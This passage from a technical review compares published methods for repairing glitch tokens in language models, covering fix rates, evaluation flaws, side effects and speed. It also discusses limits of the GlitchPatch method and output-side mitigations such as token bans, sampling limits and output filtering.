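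The earlier methods did much better in their inventors' own tests. Zhang and colleagues reported an average fix rate of 50% for GlitchProber, twice the figure in the table. They used five older models and tested only repetition. The choice of task doesn't seem to explain the gap, because GlitchProber's rate was 23% when Tang and colleagues counted only tokens that had failed repetition.

Fan and colleagues reported 87% for GlitchCleaner on the same five models, and 95% on Llama-3.1-8B, where Tang and colleagues measured 68%. The higher figures are probably too optimistic. Fan and colleagues trained the extra weights on a prompt to repeat each glitch token, then tested them with the same prompt and tokens, so a model can pass by memorising the answers. Their comparison with GlitchProber also has a problem, because they took its fix rates from Zhang and colleagues' paper and applied them to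 a different list of glitch tokens without running GlitchProber on that list.

The USENIX abstract on GlitchEdit reports how much unsafe answers fell but gives no fix rate. The 85% figure for GlitchPatch also comes from its inventors, who chose its replacements by testing the same three abilities that decide the final score, though with different prompts. On their more practical tasks, such as answering questions about a named entity, the four methods ranked in the same order. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points with GlitchProber, 6.7 with GlitchEdit, 12.7 with GlitchCleaner and 22.6 with GlitchPatch. The order therefore seems more reliable than the exact percentages.

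Published measurements of side effects differ even more, especially for GlitchProber. Zhang and colleagues found that it lowered Llama 2's MMLU score from 45.3% to 41.7%. In Fan and colleagues' tests, it lowered the models' average score on GSM8K's maths problems from 31.4% to 25.0%, almost entirely because Yi-6B's score fell from 40.7% to 11.2%. But Tang and colleagues averaged four benchmarks for each of three models and found that none of the older repairs lowered a model's average by more than 0.18 points.

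The speed measurements conflict as well. On Fan and colleagues' hardware, Llama 2 generated 66 tokens a second without repair, 63 with GlitchCleaner and 12 with a simple version of GlitchProber. That version was more than five times slower than the unrepaired model, whereas Tang and colleagues measured a delay of about 9% for GlitchProber. A developer considering GlitchProber would need to measure its speed and side effects on their own system.

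### Tokens and users that GlitchPatch can't help

GlitchPatch left 12.5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B unrepaired. Tang and colleagues give the reasons:

| Reason | Share of all glitch tokens |
|---|---|
| No other spelling from normal tokens | 5.0% |
| Best candidate not enough of an improvement | 5.6% |
| Replacement stored, but the token still failed the final test | 1.7% |
| Model failed every prompt with the original token, so there was nothing to compare | 0.1% |
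| Best candidate failed the last four prompts | 0.1% |

The first group consists of single bytes and other very short units. Tokens with more possible spellings were easier to fix, with a fix rate of 85% for tokens with one to three spellings and 99% for those with more than fifty. Accepting any improvement, however small, raised Qwen's overall fix rate from 87.5% to 90.2%, but Tang and colleagues kept the stricter rule because they expected the extra replacements to be less stable.

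The table fits only one version of one model. Even in models that share a vocabulary, such as Llama-3.1 8B and 70B, the same replacement may work differently. A developer who fine-tunes the model or changes its tokenizer has to test the new model for glitch tokens and then rebuild the table, because GlitchPatch has no effect on tokens that aren't in it. Building the table took from 22 minutes for Mistral-7B to about two hours for Llama-3.1-70B. That is short compared with training, but a company that updates its models often would have to repeat it regularly.

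GlitchPatch also requires control over the tokens that enter the model. Providers and people who run open models have this control, but customers of a closed service usually send plain text. They can try changing the text, for example by writing "fort awesome" for "fortawesome". That may be enough for a question about the icon library, but not for code or serial numbers, where the extra space is an error. A company can also remove known glitch strings from prompts, or reject prompts that contain them, but then nobody can ask about the things those strings name.

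### When the model writes the junk itself

GlitchPatch changes only the model's input, so it can't stop the model from generating a lottery phrase in place of a tool call. To handle such errors, developers have to limit which tokens the model can generate or check the output afterwards.

Top-p sampling is enough for junk tokens that appear by chance, but with p = 0.99 it removes at most 1% of the probability. In the earlier example of a blocked control token, the junk tokens together had a 20% probability, so at least 19% would remain. Lowering p to 0.8 might remove them, but it would also remove many reasonable words elsewhere in the answer.

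The serving software can also ban particular tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero. This is safe for reserved entries and for tokens that never occurred in training, because they were never the correct next token in training. Banning GPT-4o's 912 polluted Chinese tokens has a small drawback, because when a translation needs a phrase such as "watch online", the model would have to write it with a less familiar sequence of shorter tokens. Since the model can still write phrases this way, a ban doesn't reliably keep spam out of the output.

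Banning the lottery phrases wouldn't repair a broken tool call either. If the model can't write the control token that belongs there, it would write another wrong token instead. The output might look less alarming, but the tool still wouldn't run. The provider has to find out why the control token is missing.

Incomplete tokens are easier to control. After the bytes E5 A4, only a byte from 80 to BF can complete the character, so the software can ban every token that begins with any other byte. This prevents replacement marks in the output, although the completed character may still be wrong.

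Developers who can't change the sampling can filter the finished output. For a tool call, the program can check that the tool exists and that its arguments are valid JSON, and ask the model to try again if either check fails. If 1% of calls fail independently, one retry reduces the failure rate to 0.01%. But if the same prompt and settings cause the fault every time, the retry will fail too, and the developer pays for both attempts. The assistant that took patients' phone calls wrote valid commands followed by junk, so ignoring everything after the commands would have avoided most of the problems.

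A limit on length or repetition would also have stopped the model that repeated a tool's name until its developer restarted the server. Filtering by script is riskier, because Chinese characters in an English report about a database may be junk or may be a customer's name. The filter also has to check text before showing it, which delays answers that would otherwise appear word by word.

Output filters catch only text that looks wrong. When a model describes "fortawesome" as a game about building forts, a filter misses the mistake because every word of the answer is ordinary English. Such a mistake is easier to prevent by repairing the prompt than to detect in the answer.
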